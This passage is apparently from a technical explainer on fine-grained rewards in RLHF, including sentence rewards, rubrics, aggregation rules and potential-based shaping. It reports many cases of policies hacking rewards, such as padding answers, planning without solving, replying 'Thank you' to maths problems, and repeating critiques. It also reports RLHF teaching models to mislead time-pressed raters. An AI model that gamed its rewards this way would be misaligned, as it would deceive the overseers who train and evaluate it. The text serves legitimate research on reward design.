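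Edits don't always separate a mistake from its consequences. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, then describes what iron does. The edit replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites the description to match. The reward model treats both changes as improvements, although the sentence about iron was out of place only because of the earlier mistake.

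A written critique can give the reason for a judgement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that critique two responses before choosing between them, and compared their critiques with ones people had written about the same pairs. When the judge chose correctly, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason. These rates are approximate because another AI model compared the critiques, and two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

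Human critiques also made it easier to check the judges. In a test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time on its own, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Wang and colleagues then trained judges to match the human's main points as well as the human's choice, which improved their accuracy. Rewarding only the share of human points that a critique covered tended to cause reward hacking, because a critique that raises every possible complaint will usually include the right one, so they decided against it.

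Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues used them to derive rewards for only part of the data and trained another model to predict the rewards for the rest. This saves money, but a judge can also learn that model's mistakes.

### What a small unit leaves out

Raters can't judge a sentence such as "It doubled the following year" without the sentence before it. The QA-Feedback workers could see the whole answer, the source passages and a human-written answer when they marked individual sentences. A developer who shows raters only the sentence will save them reading time, but can't expect them to agree as often.

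Scoring small units also hides how much each error matters. In QA-Feedback, each sentence counted as either faulty or not, so a slightly wrong date got the same mark as a wrong answer to the user's question. Raters can also rate severity, but they may disagree about that too.

An omission, like the missing cause of the war, doesn't show up in any sentence of the answer. To catch omissions, Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. Of those sentences, 31% contained part of the answer, 42% important background and 27% minor background. This works when the passages contain everything a good answer needs. A request for business advice comes with no such passages, so a rater has to imagine a better answer.

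When an answer contradicts itself, for example by both recommending a drug and warning against it, a rater can see the problem but may have no good reason to blame one passage over the other, so two careful raters may blame different passages.

### Narrowing the question instead

Raters can avoid many of these problems by reading the whole response and answering a more specific question about it. Their agreement can depend heavily on the question, even when the text is the same. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts labelled the same 100 replies from AI models to users who had disagreed with them. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but only 0.54 on what happened to the disputed claim. An AI judge's agreement with a human on the second question was similar, at 0.52.

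DeepMind used narrower questions for its dialogue model Sparrow in 2022. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes how researchers wrote rules for the model's behaviour and human raters marked violations. A separate reward model learned to predict these violations, and training Sparrow with both this model and an ordinary preference model reduced rule-breaking. OpenAI later broke its safety rules into simple statements and calculated a reward from an AI judge's answers about them.

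Wang and Xiong generated the rules automatically. Their system has a reasoning model explain why raters preferred one response to another, then turns the explanations into general rules. A smaller model checks each response against each rule. They use the share of rules the response satisfies as a reward and add it to the ordinary reward model's score. Over two passes through the data, the policy trained this way kept its win rate, while the win rate of a policy trained with ordinary GRPO declined.

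The yes-or-no answers weren't especially stable. When Wang and Xiong asked the checking model the same questions 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time. The win rate also depended on requiring concise responses. In the main experiment, a response satisfied a rule only if it was also concise. Without that condition, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 fell from 21.6% to 16.5% or lower, about the same as the best policy trained without rules (16.8%).

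### More criteria, more targets

Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes and anything the criteria leave out.

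In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that three frontier models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The stronger judge costs much more to run, and each extra criterion adds to the cost, so developers have a reason to use weaker judges, which policies exploit more.

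In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the response left one out. Splitting such a criterion would make it easier to judge, but each part would then earn points separately.

A better judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It's much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it might go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of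 a criterion that rewards a recommendation to see a healthcare provider, which the policy can satisfy with the same boilerplate every time.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to judge whether the answer handled the main decision appropriately, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

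Adding the name of a relevant item to the untrained model's answers, without any analysis, raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The same study then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how many separate items earned points:

| How the judge scored the same criteria | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score |
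|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| A few groups, each counting only if every criterion in it held | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The whole list at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |

This is fairly direct evidence that many small criteria give the policy more targets to exploit. It can make up for a difficult criterion with several easy ones, and it has fewer ways to do so when the judge considers them together. Limiting the length of responses barely helped (27.1). But combining the criteria recovered less than 40% of the loss. Much of the rest could be because the rubrics omit important faults, which is the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give.

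The effect also depends on the subject. When each criterion was scored separately, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. AI judges gave all these scores, including those on the physicians' criteria.

Other researchers keep the separate criteria and try to make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on a template that satisfies recurring ones such as "uses clear language". *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training.

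### Wrong answers that convince raters

Raters can also fail because they don't have enough time to check a response. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people working under time limits. The tasks were question answering and programming, where a polished explanation or plausible code can take much longer to check than to read.

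Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on how well a model explained its answer, and raters often chose "unsure". Wen and colleagues conclude that the earlier models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because their reward was imperfect. Splitting an answer into claims could give a hurried rater checks they can finish in the available time, but it wouldn't help with a bug caused by how two pieces of code interact.

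Those models are now old, but a similar effect appears with the AI judges of 2026. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge sometimes accepted answers that an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half after it.

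## When does a finer reward change what the policy should do?

Even if a judge scores every unit exactly as the designer intended, the training algorithm still needs one total to maximise for each response. The aggregation rule combines the unit scores into that total, and the choice of rule affects which exploits raise it.

Take an invented example. A user asks why their bread dough didn't rise, and a judge scores each sentence of the answer from 0 to 1 for how accurate, clear and relevant it is. The policy could write any of these:

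- A sound answer explains the likely cause in three good sentences, which score 0.9 each.
- A padded answer has the same three sentences, then seven true but unnecessary ones about the history of baking, which score 0.6 each.
- A flawed answer has ten sentences. Nine score 0.9, but an early one tells the user to mix the yeast with boiling water, which would kill it. That sentence scores 0.1.
- An empty answer reads "Let's work out why your dough didn't rise" and stops. The sentence is friendly, relevant and free of mistakes, so it scores 0.95.

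| Answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Padded | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Empty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sound answer doesn't win under any of these rules. The flawed answer has the highest sum, and the empty answer wins under the other three. Without the empty answer, the sound one would win under the mean and the minimum but tie with the flawed one under the last score, which doesn't reflect the boiling water.

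The same incentives appear beyond this example. If the unit scores are summed, every unit with a positive score adds to the total, so the policy gains by writing more. If they are averaged, a new unit helps only if it beats the current average, so the policy does best by writing only the kind of sentence that scores highest. If the reward is the minimum score, an extra unit can lower it but never raise it, so short responses are less risky. If only the last score counts, the policy can neglect everything before the last unit, unless the judge scores that unit in light of the whole text. In that case the last score is close to a score for the whole response.

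Designers often sum rewards without deciding to. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write outcome, step and token rewards in the same framework, where the standard objective is the expected sum. Summing makes no difference with an outcome reward, because there is only one term. But a developer who switches to step scores without changing the algorithm starts rewarding the number of steps as well as their quality.

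Summing also makes the zero point of the scores matter. Adding 10 to the score of every whole response leaves their order unchanged, but adding a constant to every unit score rewards the policy for each unit it writes, and subtracting one penalizes it for each. If the designer subtracts 0.8 from every unit score in the bread example, the sound answer has the highest sum, 0.3, and the flawed answer has 0.2. If the designer subtracts 0.9, the empty answer wins with 0.05 to the sound answer's 0. The sound answer wins only when the constant is between about 0.79 and 0.87, and a different set of answers would need a different constant.

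### Paying for changes in a running score

There is a way to give every unit its own reward without creating any of these incentives. The judge scores the text so far, instead of each unit by itself, and the designer pays each unit the change it makes to that score. Let $s_0$ be the prompt, $s_t$ the prompt plus the first $t$ units of the response, and $\Phi(s_t)$ the score of the text at that point. Unit $t$ earns $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$. When the payments for a response of $n$ units are added up, every score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

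$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

This kind of collapsing sum is called a telescoping sum. All responses to a prompt share the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so the policy is maximising the score of the finished response, just as it would with a single reward at the end.

Suppose the running score for the question about dough starts at 0.2, and the three good sentences raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They earn 0.3, 0.25 and 0.15, a total of 0.7. Seven sentences on the history of baking that leave the score at 0.9 earn nothing, and neither does an opening line that leaves it at 0.2. The advice about boiling water might lower the score by 0.6, which would give the policy a reward of −0.6.

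The sound answer now gets the most reward, but only because the judge gave it the highest final score. If the judge raises the running score by 0.02 for each needless sentence, the padded answer gets more reward than the sound one, just as it would with one score for the whole response. Telescoping rewards rank all policies in the same order as the final score does, so they neither add nor remove hacks at the optimum. This remains true with the drift penalty, because the total reward for every response to the prompt shifts by the same amount.

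Even when a finer reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it can change how soon training finds good answers or hacks. It credits a good sentence directly, so training doesn't need many whole responses to identify which sentence deserved the credit. Most developers stop training long before the policy reaches an optimum, so two rewards with the same optimum can still produce different models.

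### The conditions for neutrality

This construction comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who studied how to add extra rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. Researchers call such additions reward shaping, and they use it when the original reward arrives too rarely to learn from. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the safe form of the extra reward is

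$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. Language-model training often sets it to 1, which gives the plain differences above.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows why the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward the policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the extra reward, this becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. An inaccurate potential can slow training, but it can't make a worse policy optimal.

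*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks of finite length, the potential must be zero in every final state. Suppose a rule already gives a reward of $R$ for a correct answer, and the designer adds shaping with the running score as the potential. The three good sentences then receive 0.3, 0.25 and −0.75 on top of $R$, because the potential drops from 0.75 to zero when the response ends. These additions total −0.2 for every response to the prompt. If the designer forgets the final deduction,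 the final score of 0.9 stays in the total, and the policy maximises $R$ plus the judge's score. A high score from the judge can then make up for a wrong answer.

The discount also matters. If the algorithm discounts later rewards but the designer rewards each step by the plain difference in score, an improvement made early in the response counts for more than the same improvement made late, so the policy's total depends on the order in which it presents things.

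Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* relies on a 2012 proof that it may. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes shaping with a model that estimates length token by token, recommends keeping that model fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. The algebra suggests a way to reconcile them, since the scores cancel as long as the designer deducts the same $\Phi(s_t)$ on one unit that was credited on the unit before. A developer who scores a finished response with one version of the model meets this condition, even if the model changes before the next response. But if the changing model also sets the final reward, each update changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise.

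PPO already does something similar, using its value model's prediction as the potential. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the advantage as essentially a shaped reward. PPO can therefore credit single tokens while the policy's objective remains the score of the whole response.

### Rewards that count gains and ignore losses

The classic example of rewards that don't cancel comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent whenever it moved closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

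If an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point per metre of progress towards a goal 100 metres away, riding straight there earns 100 points. A loop that goes 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 points, so eleven loops earn more than reaching the goal, and the agent can keep looping. If it also lost 1 point per metre moved away from the goal, each loop would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that weren't differences of potentials, and showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals.

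Unlike a bicycle ridden in a circle, a text can't return to an earlier state, because every token stays on the page, but its running score can return to an earlier value. If a designer rewards each step that improves a solution and doesn't penalize steps that make it worse, a policy can repeatedly make a mistake, correct it, and collect the reward for the correction until it reaches the length limit.

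Giving each bonus only once stops the policy from looping to collect it again, but the bonus can still change which of two runs scores higher. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about rewards that language models wrote for other learning agents, and contrasts one-time milestone bonuses with bonuses at every step, which can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. A chat model that gets a single bonus for stating a plan, for instance, might prefer a planned answer to a better one without a plan.

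The same gap explains why an AI judge learned to write too many criticisms when Wang and colleagues rewarded its critiques for recall of a human critic's points. Recall does not penalize false complaints. The judge's training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse.

The new reward required an F1 above 0.5. If the human critic made two points, a judge that makes twenty, including both of those, has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 is only 0.18.

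That held for a while, but in longer runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its outputs became very long and the reward for critiques rose, but it picked the better response less often. Repetition can raise the reward by increasing precision if the scorer counts every copy. A critique with one correct point and one false one has an F1 of 0.5 against the same human critic, which just misses the threshold. If it states the correct point nine times and every copy counts, precision is 90% and F1 is 0.64. Wang and colleagues then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before doing anything else.

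### The sum and the minimum in real training

The most detailed comparison of aggregation rules in training comes from mathematics. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch in how developers used process reward models. To choose the best of many finished solutions, they usually scored each one by its lowest step score, but the standard training algorithm added the step scores together.

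Write $r_i$ for the score of step $i$ in a solution of $n$ steps. Under the sum, the credit for a step is the discounted total of its own score and all later ones:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i\Big]$$

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If $w$ is the worst step, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

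The worst step and those before it share responsibility for the minimum score, because they led to it. Later steps get no credit, because they can't change that score.

PURE doesn't need a new training algorithm for this. It transforms the step scores so that an ordinary sum comes out close to their minimum:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1, and it gives the largest weights to the lowest scores. A lower temperature $T$ shifts more of the weight to them. With $T=0.1$, the setting in the main experiments, the one bad sentence in the flawed answer about dough gets 99.7% of the weight. That answer's scores add up to 8.2 before the transformation and 0.10 after it.

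Cheng and colleagues show how the two rules credited a solution from a real training run. The solution had three planning steps, followed by six calculation steps that contained several mistakes. Under the sum, the planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step got a negative credit. An update on those credits teaches the policy to plan more and calculate less. Under the minimum, all nine steps got a small negative credit, and the largest, −0.32, went to the first wrong step.

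For the experiments, they trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. At the time, the model had the best average score on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. They then trained three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 problems. Some runs used only process rewards, some used only a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and some combined process rewards on every problem with verifiable rewards on a tenth of them.

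Both runs that used the sum collapsed at step 25, including the one with verifiable rewards. By step 80, their policies averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the starting model. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. Process rewards also sped up learning. On one benchmark, policies trained with them reached the same accuracy as the policy trained with verifiable rewards alone in only about 30% as many steps.

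Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At step 270 of the run with process rewards only, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

| Starting model | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | Process rewards only | Process rewards plus 10% verifiable |
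|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 (reported as 49.3) | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

These are average accuracies at each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later collapse. The main result is a rise from 49.3 to 53.3 when a tenth of the problems had verifiable rewards. But the mean of the five scores behind the 49.3 is 48.3, and nearly all of the gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. Adding verifiable rewards also helped the other two models, by 2 and 3 points. The training curves are better evidence that verifiable rewards help, because the mixed run avoided the hacking at step 270.

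### Three ways the policies cheated

Cheng and colleagues describe three hacks, each with a different cause.

When the later scores were added up, policies wrote plans without solving anything. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply and how to combine the results, but never put in a number. The reward model scored planning steps higher than other steps, and the sum widened the gap.

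Another hack came from the baseline, the typical reward that the algorithm subtracts to get an advantage. In one version, the algorithm subtracted the average step reward once for every step. Suppose two solutions each earn 0.5 in total and the baseline is 0.2 per step. A solution with two steps ends up with 0.1, and one with five steps ends up with −0.5. The policies learned to put everything into one step by leaving out the blank lines that marked where steps ended. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

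At step 270, the policies hacked the reward by replying to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processed the text from left to right, so its score for a step could not depend on whether another step followed, and a harmless opening got a high score. As the bread example suggests, using the minimum step score does not prevent this hack, because the response contains no bad step to lower it. Checking the final answer does prevent it, since "Thank you" is never the solution.

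Verifiable rewards can also accept bad responses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards and kept the verifiable ones. At step 361, some very long and repetitive responses reached the right final answer, and the checker passed them. By step 365, training had collapsed. Giving repetitive responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

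The title *Stop Summation* is broader than these results support. Summing scores for the quality of each step failed, but the experiments didn't test summing the changes in a running score. That sum telescopes to the final score minus the initial one, so it can't reward a policy for the number of steps. Some of the instability may also come from the size of the rewards. Cheng and colleagues point out that a sum can grow with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score.

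When a solution's reward is the minimum of its step scores, even random mistakes by the judge push the policy towards fewer steps. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good steps at random, a sound three-step solution has a 14% chance of containing at least one false failure, and a sound ten-step solution has a 40% chance. The minimum also gives no credit for fixing a mistake. A solution that does so and reaches the right answer still gets the score of its worst step, unless the judge withholds the penalty for mistakes that are later fixed.

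### Whether step scores are needed at all

Step scores are expensive to collect and introduce new exploits, so it matters how much a developer would lose by using only outcome rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, treat this as a question about data. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the value of a response is the sum of these rewards. The learner receives the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a scale between the two, in which the learner receives a label every $k$ steps.

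Total rewards can reveal the reward for each step if the same steps appear in different combinations. If steps A and B are together worth 5, A and C are worth 7, and B and C are worth 6, then A is worth 3, B 2 and C 4. Jia and colleagues do the equivalent for noisy data on a large scale by choosing the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals.

The fitted rewards might value one step too highly and another too low, yet still match every total in the data because the errors cancel. They would then overestimate the total for a new policy that uses only the overvalued step. Jia and colleagues prove that this error is limited if many different responses pass through the same states. When responses reach a state by different routes, errors in the early steps can't all cancel against the same later steps, so they show up in the totals.

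Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is, up to a constant factor,

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of responses in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to take a given step in a given state.

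Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole responses under the two policies, and the ratio between them can become very large. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the complete response is about a million times as likely. When many routes lead through the same states, $C$ can stay far smaller than this ratio. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Because of these factors, a task with four times as many steps and the same coverage needs 64 times as much data for the same guarantee.

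This result is weakest for language models. When each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. Step A after one opening and step A after another count as different steps, and the equations no longer share any unknowns. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting $C$ becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole responses. A reward model can recognise that two differently worded steps are similar, but the bound does not account for this. The result also covers only data collected in advance, whereas RLHF usually generates new responses during training.

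Their other main result applies more directly to current practice. Developers often estimate step labels from outcomes instead of paying people to write them. They stop a solution after some step, have a model finish it many times, and record how often the final answer is right. This estimates a Q-function, the expected outcome after taking that step. The advantage is the Q-function minus the expected outcome before the step.

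Jia and colleagues prove that maximising the sum of advantages has the same optimal policy as maximising the outcome reward. This holds whichever model finishes the solutions, even a weak one. For text, where the policy's own tokens fully determine the next state, the advantage is the outcome reward shaped with expected success as the potential. When the advantages are summed, the shaping terms cancel except for a starting value that the policy can't change. Maximising the sum of Q-values has no such guarantee, and Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the largest possible reward.

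Suppose the chance of success is 50% at the start. A correct proof in three steps raises it to 90%, 95% and 100%, so its Q-values sum to 2.85. A rambling attempt keeps the chance at 80% for nine steps and then gives a wrong answer, so its Q-values sum to 7.2. The rambling attempt scores higher because the sum counts its 80% chance nine times, even though it fails. The advantages sum to 0.5 for the proof and −0.5 for the rambling attempt. The difference in length makes the problem easy to see here, but the problem also arises in the task that Jia and colleagues construct, where every attempt has the same number of steps.

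## What happens when each sentence or passage gets its own reward?

After collecting the error marks in QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues trained policies on rewards for single sentences and parts of sentences. Later work on sentence rewards often builds on this method, which they called Fine-Grained RLHF. The policies each had under a billion parameters, which was small even for 2023.

Several reward models can score the same response in this method, and each one uses its own units. Reward model $k$ cuts the response into $L_k$ units, and pays for unit $j$ at the token $T_{k,j}$ where that unit ends. The reward at token $t$ is

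$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_{k,j})\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the token where a unit ends and 0 everywhere else, $R_k$ is the score, and $w_k$ is the weight the designer gives to that reward model. The last term is the usual drift penalty. PPO then maximises the total, so the policy has the same incentives as under any reward summed over units.

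### Toxicity, one sentence at a time

In the first experiment, GPT-2 large continued sentences from the web that tend to lead it to write toxic text. The rewards were based on scores from Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human ratings, which rates text from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward, 1 minus the toxicity score of its whole continuation. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. A sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore earned −0.5.

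These sentence rewards telescope to a constant minus the toxicity of the finished text, so both policies had the same objective apart from the drift penalty. Any difference between them should come mostly from credit assignment.

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more than a single reward for the whole text did. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations for each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text (lower usually means more fluent), was 9.58 for the untrained model, 11.75 with one reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards.

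Wu and colleagues tuned the two policies separately, aiming for similar fluency, and ended up with a drift penalty three times as strong for the policy with one reward. A stronger penalty kept toxicity higher in their tuning runs, so this difference may explain part of the toxicity gap. But even with its weaker penalty, the policy with sentence rewards was more fluent as well as less toxic.

This experiment measured final quality and could not detect hacking of the toxicity score, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the test result. For example, if adding a bland sentence after an insult lowers Perspective's score, both policies earn reward for adding it and their test results improve. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, enough for only a few sentences.

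### Three rewards for a long answer

The second experiment used the questions and passages from QA-Feedback. The policy was T5-large, which was first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Three reward models scored its answers, one for each kind of fault the workers had marked. The relevance model gave each sub-sentence +1 if it detected no fault and −1 if it did. The factuality model did the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gave the whole answer one score. Their weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order.

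None of these reward models was very accurate. The relevance model agreed with the human label on 69.6% of sub-sentences. The factuality model agreed on 77.8% of sentences, but always answering "no error" would have been right for 68% of the sentences in its training data. The policy trained on overall preferences was a weak baseline, because its reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time.

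Crowdworkers compared the final policies' answers to 200 test questions. They judged answers from the policy trained with three rewards more complete than those from the policy trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The policy trained with three rewards also made fewer factual errors and gave fewer irrelevant or repetitive details, while training on overall preferences had made relevance worse than before RL. But workers preferred its answers overall only 30.5% of the time, against 24.5% for the other policy's, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

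The experiment changed the unit size, the questions put to the raters and the accuracy of the reward models at once, so it can't show that smaller units caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues used human judgements, which are independent of the reward models, only to evaluate the finished policies. They didn't track those judgements against the reward during training, so the comparison measures final quality rather than hacking.

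They came closer to measuring hacking when they removed one reward model at a time:

| Rewards used in training | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Overlap with human answer (Rouge) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 43.1 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 44.3 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 38.5 | 179 |
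| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 43.2 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 43.6 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, and its answers averaged 179 tokens, with a limit of 200. The completeness reward nearly tripled, while word overlap with the human-written answers fell below its level before training. This pattern is typical of reward hacking, though word overlap is a crude measure of quality and falls when an answer is long. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, the policy described the salvage operation and gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

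Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly and made things up. It gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, although the passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation for the victims.

### When an extra sentence pays

The lengths in the table follow from the way +1 and −1 scores add up. If a unit has a probability $p$ of being judged clean, its expected reward is

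$$p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 50%. With one reward model, the policy gains by adding any unit that is more likely than not to pass, however little it helps the reader.

With several reward models, a unit can fail one check and still pay. Suppose an extra sentence has two sub-sentences and an 80% chance of passing the factuality check, close to the rate for all sentences. The factuality reward is worth $0.5\times(0.8-0.2)=0.3$ on average. If each sub-sentence has a probability $q$ of being judged relevant and the relevance weight is $w$, the extra sentence pays when

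$$0.3+2w(2q-1)>0$$

At the standard weight of 0.3, the condition is $q>25\%$. A true sentence therefore adds to the reward even if each half of it will probably be marked irrelevant. Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights, and the lengths moved in the direction this sum predicts:

| Relevance weight | Break-even chance of being judged relevant | Average length | Judged relevant | Judged factual |
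|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

The break-even figures are rough because they leave out the drift penalty and the completeness reward, but they also explain what happened when one reward was missing. Without the relevance reward, 77% of sentences passed the factuality check, so each sentence received an average reward of about 0.27, and irrelevant sentences weren't penalized. Without the factuality reward, a remark needed a better than even chance of being judged relevant to increase the expected reward, and background material rarely has that.

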